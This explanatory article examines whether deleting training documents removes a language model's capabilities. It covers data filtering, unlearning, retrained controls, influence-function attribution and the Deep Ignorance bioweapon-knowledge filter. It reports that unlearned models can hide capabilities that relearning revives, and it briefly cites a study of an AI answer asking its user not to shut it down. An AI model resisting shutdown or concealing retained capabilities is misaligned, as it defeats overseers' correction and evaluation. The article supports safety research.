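# Does deleting the documents behind an AI capability remove it, or does the model rebuild it?

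## What deleting a capability's documents means and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program runs through an enormous collection of documents in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give a higher probability to the words that actually came next. The model's capabilities at the end of pretraining come from what was in those documents.

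A developer who does not want a model to have a capability can try deleting the documents it would learn that capability from. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining dataset and trained models from scratch on the rest. Deletion may not remove the capability, because a search can miss documents and a model can infer some things from what is left.

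The documents to be deleted are the supporting documents, those whose presence in the training data makes a model better at a given capability. Training data attribution methods estimate which documents these are.

### How a model comes to know a fact

A model rarely learns a fact from one mention in one document. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that a fact's probability rises a little each time it appears in the training data, and that the model forgets part of the gain between appearances. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text, with each person appearing between one and 256 times, and trained small models of about 40 million parameters (weights). The models rarely retained facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement in recall came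 between roughly 10 and 100 appearances.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a different range for models of 360 million parameters on a multiple-choice test, with fast gains up to about 300 exposures and a plateau near 1,000. So the number depends on the model, the data and the test. Varied restatements also helped in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), where models trained repeatedly on the same statement could often give a roughly right answer, but did worse under strict marking when they had to apply the fact or combine it with something else.

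Take an invented example in which 40 documents in a corpus state that the engineer Ines Mavrin designed the Orrel Bridge. Another 200 hint at it. For example, a photo caption places her on the scaffolding, and a hotel's history page mentions the two winters she spent in the town. Two more documents reveal the fact only when combined. A council minute records that the winner of the 1931 Tarn Prize designed the bridge, and a list of prizewinners gives Mavrin for 1931. Going by Lu and Zhang's figures, a small model would have a fair chance of learning the fact from the 40 statements, but almost no chance of learning either of the two prize facts from a single document.

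After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. But it may need to add little. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a program, counting its code, data and weight changes, someone must add to a model to reach a given score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one picture. Models straight out of pretraining could reach the same strong scores as fine-tuned ones, but sometimes only with megabytes or gigabytes added. A capability can therefore be present in the weights but hardly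 show until someone trains the model a bit more, which makes it hard to prove that the capability is gone.

### Knowledge, skills and propensities

"Capability" covers knowledge, skills and propensities, which depend on documents in different ways. Knowledge means facts a model can state, such as who designed a bridge. A skill is a procedure it can carry out, such as long division or finding a bug in a program. A propensity is a way it tends to behave, such as flattering the user or refusing certain requests.

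Knowledge is the most promising target for deletion. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small subset of the training documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any particular knowledge. This hypothesis would explain why filtering worked for their biology facts, while other groups that filtered toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to attack. Propensities still depend on documents, however. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on more favourable text about AI still behaved better than the baseline after identical fine-tuning.

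A skill may have no specific set of documents to delete. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give the example of edge detection, the ability to find outlines in images. Many different training examples may contribute to this ability, and no natural subset of the data corresponds to it.

### Filtering, unlearning and the retrained control

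There are two ways to delete a capability's documents. Filtering removes documents or passages from the data before training begins. Unlearning changes a finished model so that it acts as if it had never seen certain data. The main attraction of unlearning is that it avoids the full training run that filtering requires, which is often infeasible at the scale of the largest models.

Both answer to the same standard. Call the full training data D and the forget set, the documents whose effect is to go, F. The retrained control is a model that somebody trains from scratch on D without F. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that nothing short of matching this control deserves the name "machine unlearning". Training involves chance, in the starting weights and the order of the documents, so the same data can produce many slightly different models, and the formal definition compares probabilities.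 For every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[control in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce exactly the same spread of models. Larger values allow more difference. Nobody can check this directly for a large language model, so in practice researchers compare how the two behave.

The test needs a control because a low score on questions about F is easy to fake. A model that refuses every question will reproduce none of the deleted text, but it behaves nothing like the control, which would probably attempt an answer and get some of it partly right. Yoon and colleagues also describe a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and later has to unlearn them. If the model merely stops answering those problems, it may keep all the general reasoning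 it gained from them. Only a comparison with a model that never saw the solutions would show how much of that reasoning should be removed.

With filtering, the filtered model is the retrained control, so the experimenter needs a matching model trained on unfiltered data for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models with 6.9 billion parameters each and identical training settings. Their simplest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, so they trained the filtered models for slightly more than one full pass over the data to bring every model to the same 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). EleutherAI's accompanying blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, therefore attributes any difference in capability to the difference in data.

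Because a control can be expensive to train, Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy of the model from before F entered training, as long as researchers say what they used. A more serious problem is that the control may still have the capability. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) put the phrase "gold standard" in quotation marks for this reason in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the character appears in people's holiday photographs.

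Triantafillou and colleagues deal with this by splitting the task in two. "Untraining" removes the influence of the listed examples. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, removes everything in the data that conveys the same concept, so its control must be trained without that complete set, which usually nobody can list. For the bridge, a control trained without the 40 statements and one trained without all 242 documents are different models, and there is no reason to expect them to give the same answers. A control shows what a model would be like without the listed documents, but not whether the list was complete.

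### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

After a deletion, the capability may be gone. It may survive through leakage, which is supporting material that the filter failed to remove, such as a forty-first document, perhaps in Portuguese, that names Mavrin as the designer. The model may regain it by recomposition, from data that does not directly teach it, for example by combining the council minute with the list of prizewinners. Or the capability may stay hidden in the weights, where further training can revive it. Only unlearning carries this last risk, because a filtered model was never trained on the deleted documents.

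| Outcome | Retrained control | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | At chance | The model stays at chance under better prompts and other tests, and relearns no faster than the control |
| Leakage | Above chance | The score falls once a closer search finds and removes more documents that teach the capability directly |
| Recomposition | Above chance | The score holds after the closer search, and falls when the experimenter removes one of the ingredients |
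| Hidden in the weights | Below the revived model | A little further training brings the capability back in the unlearned model, and the same training does nothing for the control |

Leakage and recomposition are sometimes hard to tell apart. A caption reading "Mavrin inspects her bridge" states the fact outright, while a hotel page about her two winters in town only hints at it, and a set of 200 hints will include cases in between. A workable rule is to count a document as leakage if a reader could get the answer from it alone.

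Ordinary questioning cannot show whether a capability is hidden or gone, since a model that suppresses an answer may respond just like one that lacks it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers. The remedy is a relearning test, which trains the model further after the deletion to see whether and how fast the capability returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how even training on harmless text can bring deleted answers back. The control must go through the same extra training, because text that teaches the fact would teach it to any model.

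### The retained fraction

To compare results across tests it helps to put them on one scale. The retained fraction is the share of the above-chance score that is left after deletion:

R = (score after deletion − chance) / (score before − chance)

An R of 1 means that the score did not change, and an R of 0 means that the model scores no better than guessing. Subtracting the chance score corrects for lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, with probability c of being right, its score is k + (1 − k)c, which equals c + k(1 − c). Subtracting c leaves k(1 − c), and the factor (1 − c) cancels when the result after deletion is divided by the result before. R is therefore the share of questions the model can answer without guessing after deletion, divided by the share before. Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut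 accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline, which is an R of about 0.67.

The weak point is the assumption of blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test with four options per question about biology that bears on bioweapons. Chance is 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They trained their models only until the models passed 50%. Compared with a model at exactly 50%, always picking the longest answer would give an R of 21/25, or 0.84, without using any biology. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a version of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability after adjusting for length.

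Clues in the answer options push R up. Other faults push it down, which is more dangerous because a capability can then look gone when it remains. A poor prompt may keep a model from giving an answer it knows, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried prompts with 16 solved examples. They concede that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on what a determined person could extract. A small model's failure to link two documents is also weak evidence that a model a hundred times larger would fail. Finally, R is mostly noise when the score before deletion was barely above chance. If that score was 30% and guessing would get 25%, a change of one percentage point in the score after deletion moves R by 0.2.

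### Deleting the bridge documents, group by group

A model could name one bridge's engineer correctly by luck, so suppose the corpus covers a hundred such bridges, each with its own 40 statements, 200 hints and two-document derivation. The test offers four plausible engineers for each bridge. Suppose too that the model is large enough to learn something from a single document. The scores below are invented, and each run trains a new model.

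| Documents deleted for each bridge | Score | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 1.00 |
| The 200 hints | 84% | 0.98 |
| The two-document derivation | 85% | 1.00 |
| The 40 statements | 55% | 0.50 |
| Statements and hints | 40% | 0.25 |
| Statements, hints and derivation | 25% | 0.00 |

Deleting only the hints, or only the derivation, changes almost nothing. This doesn't show that they teach nothing, because the 40 statements make them redundant. Removing documents one at a time can mislead in the same way. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a standard memorisation score for a training example, which is the probability that the model gets the example right when trained on it, minus the probability when trained without it. This difference would be close to zero for any one of the 40 statements, because the other 39 remain, even though the 40 together account for half of the above-chance score.

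Deleting the statements lowers R to 0.5, which shows that they mattered and that the model has some other route to the answer, but not which one. Deleting the hints as well lowers R to 0.25. The model could still be deriving the answer from the council minutes and the list of prizewinners, or using a statement that the search overlooked. Deleting the minutes but keeping the list would distinguish these explanations, because the list alone does not reveal who built a bridge. If the score then drops to 25%, the model was combining the two documents, and if it stays at 40%, the filter missed a statement. A small model might well have scored 25% before the minutes were deleted because it never learned them, and the experimenter would have seen no sign of recomposition.

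The last row is nearly conclusive for this model and this test. With all 242 documents deleted for every bridge, a score clearly above 25% would mean there was an undiscovered document or a clue in the answer options.

Suppose a tester instead makes the 85% model unlearn the 40 statements, and its score falls to 25%. R is then 0, compared with 0.5 from retraining. But the control for this deletion, the model in the fourth row, scores 55%, and an unlearned model that scores 30 points lower has learned to avoid the subject. Suppose the tester then trains both models briefly on text unrelated to bridges. If the control stays at 55% and the unlearned model rises to 80%, the extra 25 points come from the 40 statements, whose effect remained in the weights after unlearning.

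## Finding the documents a capability depends on

In the bridge example, the experimenter knew which 242 documents to delete. A real training corpus has no labels showing which documents a capability depends on, so someone has to find them first. The most direct way is to remove one document, retrain the model and see whether its answers change. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that testing n documents this way would take n retrainings, which is impractical for a large model. Attribution methods instead estimate how removing a document would change the answers. Most of them are based on the influence function, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s.

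### How an influence score works

An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one training document counted slightly more or less. For a document d and a query q, which is a question together with the answer under investigation, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write the score as

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

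L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For the query, it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer. For the document, it is the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each token.

The last term, ∇L(d), is the document's gradient. For each weight in the model, it gives how much the document's loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the gradient shows which weights the document affects during training and how strongly.

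H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the document's push into a movement of the weights. A weight moves less the more the model's predictions on the other documents depend on it. The query's gradient, ∇L(q), converts this movement into a change in the query's loss. A high positive score means the document helped the model give this answer. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the predicted rise in the query's loss from removing the document. Zhu and Cangelosi put a minus sign in front of the formula, so helpful documents have negative scores in their version.

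A model with two weights shows why H⁻¹ matters. Suppose the query's gradient is (−2, −2), and documents A and B have gradients (−4, 0) and (−1, −1). Without H⁻¹, the dot product with the query's gradient gives A a score of 8 and B a score of 4. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, H⁻¹ multiplies the two gradient components by 0.1 and 2. B's score then rises slightly to 4.2, while A's drops to 0.8 because its gradient is entirely on the first weight, which the rest of the training data constrains more tightly.

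For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it exactly. EK-FAC, a standard approximation, treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller tables. TRAK, another common method, first uses a random compression to reduce each gradient to 4,000 numbers in its published form. The theory also assumes that training has found the single best setting of the weights, which is not true of neural networks. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier studies in which influence scores for neural networks did not match the results of retraining.

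### Word matching and repeated retraining

Searching for documents that share words with the query takes much less compute. BM25, a standard search formula, weights rare words more heavily than common ones and corrects for document length. It does not use the model. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, BM25 took seconds on an ordinary processor, while computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took 39 hours on a data-centre graphics chip.

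BM25 does badly when the responsible documents share few words with the query. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) created such cases by corrupting training examples, for instance by changing "Italy" to "Canada" in an example about where a cheese was invented. A model fine-tuned on such examples might answer "Canada" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. For a model with one billion parameters, BM25's first 50 results contained 31% of the relevant examples. LESS, which scores a document by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's, found 50%.

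Datamodels measure the effects of actual retraining, which takes far more computation. The experimenter trains many models, each on a different random subset of the data, and records how well each one answers the query. A linear regression then gives each document a coefficient that estimates how much including it improves the answer. Jiao and colleagues note that even the approximate versions need hundreds of training runs.

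### Why a ranking is not a deletion list

Suppose that 50 documents state a fact and that any five of them are enough for the model to learn it. The model still learns the fact if one document is deleted, or even 45, because five remain. At least 46 must be deleted to prevent this, so a search that finds only 90% of the documents is not enough.

As with the 40 bridge statements, removing documents one at a time would miss this. The effects of removing each of the 50 documents separately add up to zero, but deleting all 50 together removes the fact completely.

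Datamodels can detect the dependence, but only if the random subsets are small enough. If each training run keeps half the corpus, it will keep about 25 of the 50 documents, and the chance of keeping fewer than five is about one in four billion. So every model learns the fact, and every coefficient comes out near zero. If each run keeps only a tenth of the corpus, 43% of the runs keep fewer than five documents and don't learn the fact. Including any one document then raises the chance of success by about 18.5 percentage points.

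Even these coefficients do not sum to the effect of deleting the documents together. A run that keeps a tenth of the corpus has five of the documents on average, so the coefficients predict that deleting them would cause a loss of about 92 points. But only 57% of the runs learned the fact, so the real average loss is 57 points. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) gives the general result that the average effect of deleting a group equals the sum of the individual influences plus a residual term.

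Influence functions score a group of documents by adding up the documents' individual scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the formula makes two linear approximations, one for how the weights respond to a document and one for how the query's loss responds to the weights. The real effects of retraining are not linear, so they don't simply add up. For example, if two documents are near-duplicates, removing the second after the first has a much larger effect than removing the first alone.

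In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested influence functions on logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier that takes little compute to retrain. From each of five datasets they chose 1,700 groups of training examples, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect. The predictions ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the effects. They could therefore help identify which of two groups mattered more, but were a poor guide to how much the model would lose. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the correlation does not hold, and the results may not carry over to language models, which are much more complex than logistic regression.

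Heo and colleagues correct the sum by adding a term for every pair of documents. Write uᵢ for H⁻¹∇L(dᵢ), the movement of the weights that document i causes, and K for the curvature of the query's loss. With N training documents, the predicted effect of deleting a group is

(1/N) · Σᵢ ∇L(q)ᵀuᵢ + (1/2N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ K uⱼ

The first part of the corrected estimate is the ordinary sum of scores, and the second is large when documents move the weights in similar directions. For k near-duplicates, the first part grows in proportion to k and the second in proportion to k², so the ordinary sum underestimates the effect by more as the group grows. The corrected estimate tracked the results of actual retraining better in six tests on small models. It would still fail for a fact the model can learn from any five of 50 documents, because deleting just one or two of them changes nothing.

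### A benchmark of invented facts

Redundancy also makes the documents harder to find. Yu and colleagues measured this with invented facts, so that they knew which documents taught each one. They added made-up function names and answers to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on documents explaining, for example, that the function f7 always returns v7. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote these documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated software tests. The main experiments used 50 facts, each taught by one to 50 documents. The test questions used wording and input numbers that did not occur in the documents.

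If a fact has N documents, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. BM25's recall stayed at 1.00 because the function's unusual name appears in both the question and the documents.

TRAK's recall collapsed partly because of its compression. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers per document instead of 4,000, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. Adding documents also changed how often the model trained on each one. Training stayed at about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on a lone document 200 times but on each of 50 documents only four times.

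The results got worse when Yu and colleagues added distractors, one-line documents that copied the form of the test question but described a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. The gradient methods also did poorly on a second task, where none scored above 0.32. In that task, the model learned rules such as sending a suitcase to one queue if it has a red strap and to another if it does not.

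Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way a document's score combines its tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over all of them buries the signal. (Token-level filtering, which removes passages instead of whole documents, also relies on this kind of concentration.) The usual loss weakens the signal further. If the model gives a token probability p, then

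∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

A model that has learned a fact well may assign a probability p of 0.99 to the token that states it. The factor (1 − p) makes that token's gradient a hundred times smaller, so the tokens that taught the model the fact hardly count.

The proposed fix changes the loss to use the gradient on the right-hand side, which lacks the shrinking factor, and averages only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. On a model trained with 50 documents per fact plus distractors, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. With both changes, EK-FAC also reached 1.00 on the function task but averaged only 0.55 on the sorting rules, so the fix works much better for a fact stated in a few tokens than for a rule the model has to apply to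 new objects.

### Deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining

High recall would be enough if the model depended on the same documents that state a fact. Yu and colleagues tested this on real facts by fine-tuning mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples made from encyclopedia sentences. They picked 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The dataset's annotations list 11,522 examples as stating one of these facts. They deleted either those examples or the same number chosen by an attribution method, then fine-tuned the original model again. Models retrained with nothing deleted answered 86% of the questions correctly on average.

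| Choice of 11,522 examples to delete | Share of annotated examples among them | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
| TRAK, with the new loss | 24% | 40 points | 12 points |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 points | 11 points |
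| EK-FAC, with both changes | 28% | 46 points | 14 points |

Deleting every example known to state the facts had little effect, leaving a retained fraction R of about 0.90. This assumes chance is close to zero, because the model has to produce the answer itself. Deleting the examples picked by the best attribution ranking lowered R to about 0.47, even though most of the annotated examples stayed in place.

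Yu and colleagues found that some of the top-ranked examples teach the general pattern of answers to a type of question. A model that has seen many birthplaces might guess one from a person's name. This would explain why deleting these examples also damaged other facts of the same kind. But the experiment does not show how the model kept answering after the annotated examples were deleted. The annotations may have missed some statements of the facts (leakage), or the model may have worked out the answers from related examples (recomposition). Or mT5 may have learned some of the facts in its original pretraining, which the deletion did not affect, and needed fine-tuning only to learn the answer format.

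Jiao and colleagues found the same mismatch in other models. On a smaller version of this dataset, with ten supporting examples per fact, BM25 found 87% of the supporting examples in its first 50 results for Llama 3.1 8B, while LESS found 4%. But when they removed each method's ten top-ranked examples and retrained the model, it answered correctly 39% of the time without BM25's examples and 29% without LESS's.

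They also tried this with the corrupted facts, removing the ten top-ranked examples for each altered answer. The retrained Llama 3.1 8B still gave the altered answer to 27% of the test questions when the examples were ranked by BM25, 23% when they were ranked by LESS, and only 1% when they were ranked by another gradient-similarity method.

These results can be used to compare the methods, but they don't show how much effect the deletions had. Jiao and colleagues don't report removing ten random examples as a control in either test. They tested the corrupted facts only on questions where the original model had consistently given the altered answer, and some of those answers could have disappeared in any new training run. This happened in Yu and colleagues' control, where retraining with nothing deleted lost 14% of the facts.

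### Deleting examples of a behaviour

Propensities depend even less on particular examples. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary conversations plus fewer than 100 unsafe ones, in which the assistant complied with a harmful request. They removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most responsible for unsafe behaviour. Before the removal, 86% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to one set of test requests were fully harmful. This fell to 72% when they removed the examples chosen by LESS, but stayed at 86% when they removed those chosen by Wildguard, a classifier that detects unsafe text.

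A model that never saw the unsafe conversations still gave fully harmful answers to 62% of the requests. Finding and deleting every unsafe conversation would therefore have left most of the behaviour in place. Those conversations had strengthened a tendency that came mainly from elsewhere, probably pretraining.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deletion with other ways of using the same ranking. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four open models with one to seven billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by how much they encouraged or discouraged abstention. They took the 2.5% of the data at each end of the ranking and either deleted those examples, doubled their weight in training, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. Each version started from the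 same base model and used the same order of training data.

Deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight had weak, unstable effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers worked much better. The models abstained more often when the new answers were abstentions, and less often when the new answers were confident. Rewriting the selected examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

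Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested refusals of harmful requests in the seven-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a public set of such requests, the original model had a safety score of 0.841. Deleting the examples that most encouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.825, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples so that they complied lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.631. On another test, though, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones.

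Deletion may have done so little because the remaining 97.5% of the data contains many other examples that encourage the same behaviour. Rewriting is less affected by those examples because the new answers train the model against that behaviour. Its success shows that the ranking found examples where a new answer has a large effect, but not that the model depended on the old answers.

### Facts, reasoning and larger models

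Two older studies suggest which capabilities might be easier to delete. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that as models grew, the most influential passages matched the query more in meaning and less in wording. One query was an answer in which an AI system asked its user not to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared short phrases with that answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, they dealt with related themes such as the instinct to survive. In the larger models, English passages also had more influence on answers in other languages.

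In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on how two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning problems. The answers to the factual questions often appeared in the most influential documents, and different questions relied on different documents. For the reasoning problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. Many of them demonstrated a method, such as a formula or code for calculating the slope of a line, and a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type, even when the numbers differed. Influence on the reasoning problems was also spread more evenly across documents, with each contributing less.

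These findings give another reason to expect deletion to work better for facts than for skills. A fact may disappear if a filter catches nearly every document that states it, and the model should lose little other knowledge. For a skill such as finding slopes, deleting every document that contains a particular answer should change almost nothing. The developer would have to remove the documents that demonstrate the method, and many of those, such as programming tutorials, also teach other things. For larger models, a list of documents chosen by shared words should miss more of the ones the capability depends on.

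The prediction for facts already needs a qualification, because mT5 lost little when Yu and colleagues deleted the examples that stated those facts. The prediction for skills rests on influence scores alone, because neither of the older studies repeated the pretraining without the top-ranked documents. Many small scores could mean that thousands of documents each add a little to the skill, so deleting them would weaken it gradually. They could also mean that the documents are interchangeable, as in the example of 50 documents where any five are enough. The skill would then survive until almost all of them were gone. Filtering out an entire subject with a classifier removes interchangeable documents together, so there is no need to rank them.

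## Retraining without a subject's documents

A developer who removes a whole subject from the training data doesn't need to work out which of its documents mattered most. This is cruder than deleting documents by attribution score, but so far it has produced the clearest losses of knowledge.

### Deleting every document that names both question and answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an early test of this kind on individual facts. They took quiz questions from the public TriviaQA collection and searched for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, any document that mentions both Dante and Florence counted as relevant. They checked 300 of these matches by hand. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question,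 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none.

Models did better on questions with more relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The difficulty of questions about rare facts doesn't seem to explain this, because on a similar set of questions, people were most accurate where there were fewest relevant documents.

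To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They drew 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had only a few, since the first model could rarely answer those either.

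Part of the drop may be due to shorter training rather than the missing documents. Deleting the documents for these few hundred questions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly weaker overall. Kandpal and colleagues did not train a third model without a random 30% of the pages, which would have shown how much this mattered.

Kandpal and colleagues' result still looks very different from the one Yu and colleagues got with mT5, which kept about 90% of its above-chance score after they deleted the examples annotated as stating a set of facts. Kandpal and colleagues deleted much more than statements of the facts. Their search also removed pages that make a fact easier to guess without stating it, such as a page about Dante's exile from Florence, which makes Florence a good guess for his birthplace. Their model also started from random weights,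 whereas mT5 might already have learned some of the facts in its original pretraining.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

Almost a third of a corpus is a lot to remove in order to delete a few hundred facts. Deleting a specialised subject should require removing less, because its documents share a technical vocabulary and a single paper may contain many of its facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues chose such a subject, biology relevant to bioweapons, and measured knowledge of it with the WMDP-Bio test.

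The filter has two stages. The first flags every document that contains at least two technical terms from a list of 6,178. To build the list, the researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that the makers of the test had labelled as covering the subject. They then dropped terms that also appeared widely in other biology papers. In the second stage, a much smaller model called ModernBERT classifies the flagged documents, and those it labels harmless go back into the training data.

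On a test set of labelled documents, the keyword stage caught 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. The 98% figure is probably too high, because the ordinary web pages in the test set all came from documents that the keyword list had already flagged. Any web pages that the list had missed were therefore left out of the test.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. Nearly a third of this second mixture was academic text, such as scientific papers and encyclopedia articles, included partly to give the unfiltered model a good chance of learning the subject. The "strong" filter used only the keyword stage on both sets and removed 8.42% of the documents from the web text and 9.36% from the second mixture. The "weak" filter treated the web text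 the same way but added the classifier for the second mixture, where it removed 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation, even when both stages ran on all the data.

### Scores after filtering

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the multiple-choice and completion versions of WMDP-Bio described earlier. In the completion version, the options never appear together. Random guessing scores 25% on both. The last column shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

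| Filter on web text | Filter on final mixture | Multiple choice | R | Completion | R | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 1.00 | 36.3% | 1.00 | 56.1% |
| Keywords (strong) | Keywords | 35.4% | 0.58 | 24.4% | −0.05 | 55.5% |
| Keywords (weak) | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 0.50 | 26.8% | 0.16 | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 0.57 | 25.7% | 0.07 | 57.4% |
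| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 0.65 | 25.2% | 0.02 | 56.2% |

All four filtered models scored close to chance on the completion questions, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. General ability hardly changed, and three of the four filtered models averaged slightly higher than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that this surprised them, because the keyword filter had removed so much harmless text. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

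The multiple-choice results are less impressive, because at least half of the above-chance score remained in every case. Guessable questions don't seem to explain this. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the most guessable ones, and a separate breakdown shows that guessability made little difference to R. With the strong filter, R was 0.54 on all the questions, 0.50 on the guessable ones and 0.53 on the rest.

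Some questions containing clues to their answers may have survived this cleaning, since it removed only those that three other models had all guessed correctly. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the labelled papers with false facts, and added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. They expected scores to fall further, but the false papers often raised them. False papers should not teach a model the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the test.

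Or the filtered models may have kept some real knowledge, enough to eliminate a wrong option but not enough to rank the right answer first without seeing the alternatives. The completion version is harder for every model, so a model with a little knowledge could score at chance on it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model of similar size, scored 65% on the multiple-choice version and 46% on the completion version.

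Random error could also hide some capability that survived the strong filter. With 1,076 completion questions, a measured score of 24.4% is compatible with a true score of about 27%. Because the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on these questions, that would be an R of nearly 0.2. The multiple-choice test probably overstates what the strong filter left behind, and the completion test may understate it.

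O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filter had merely removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 more questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

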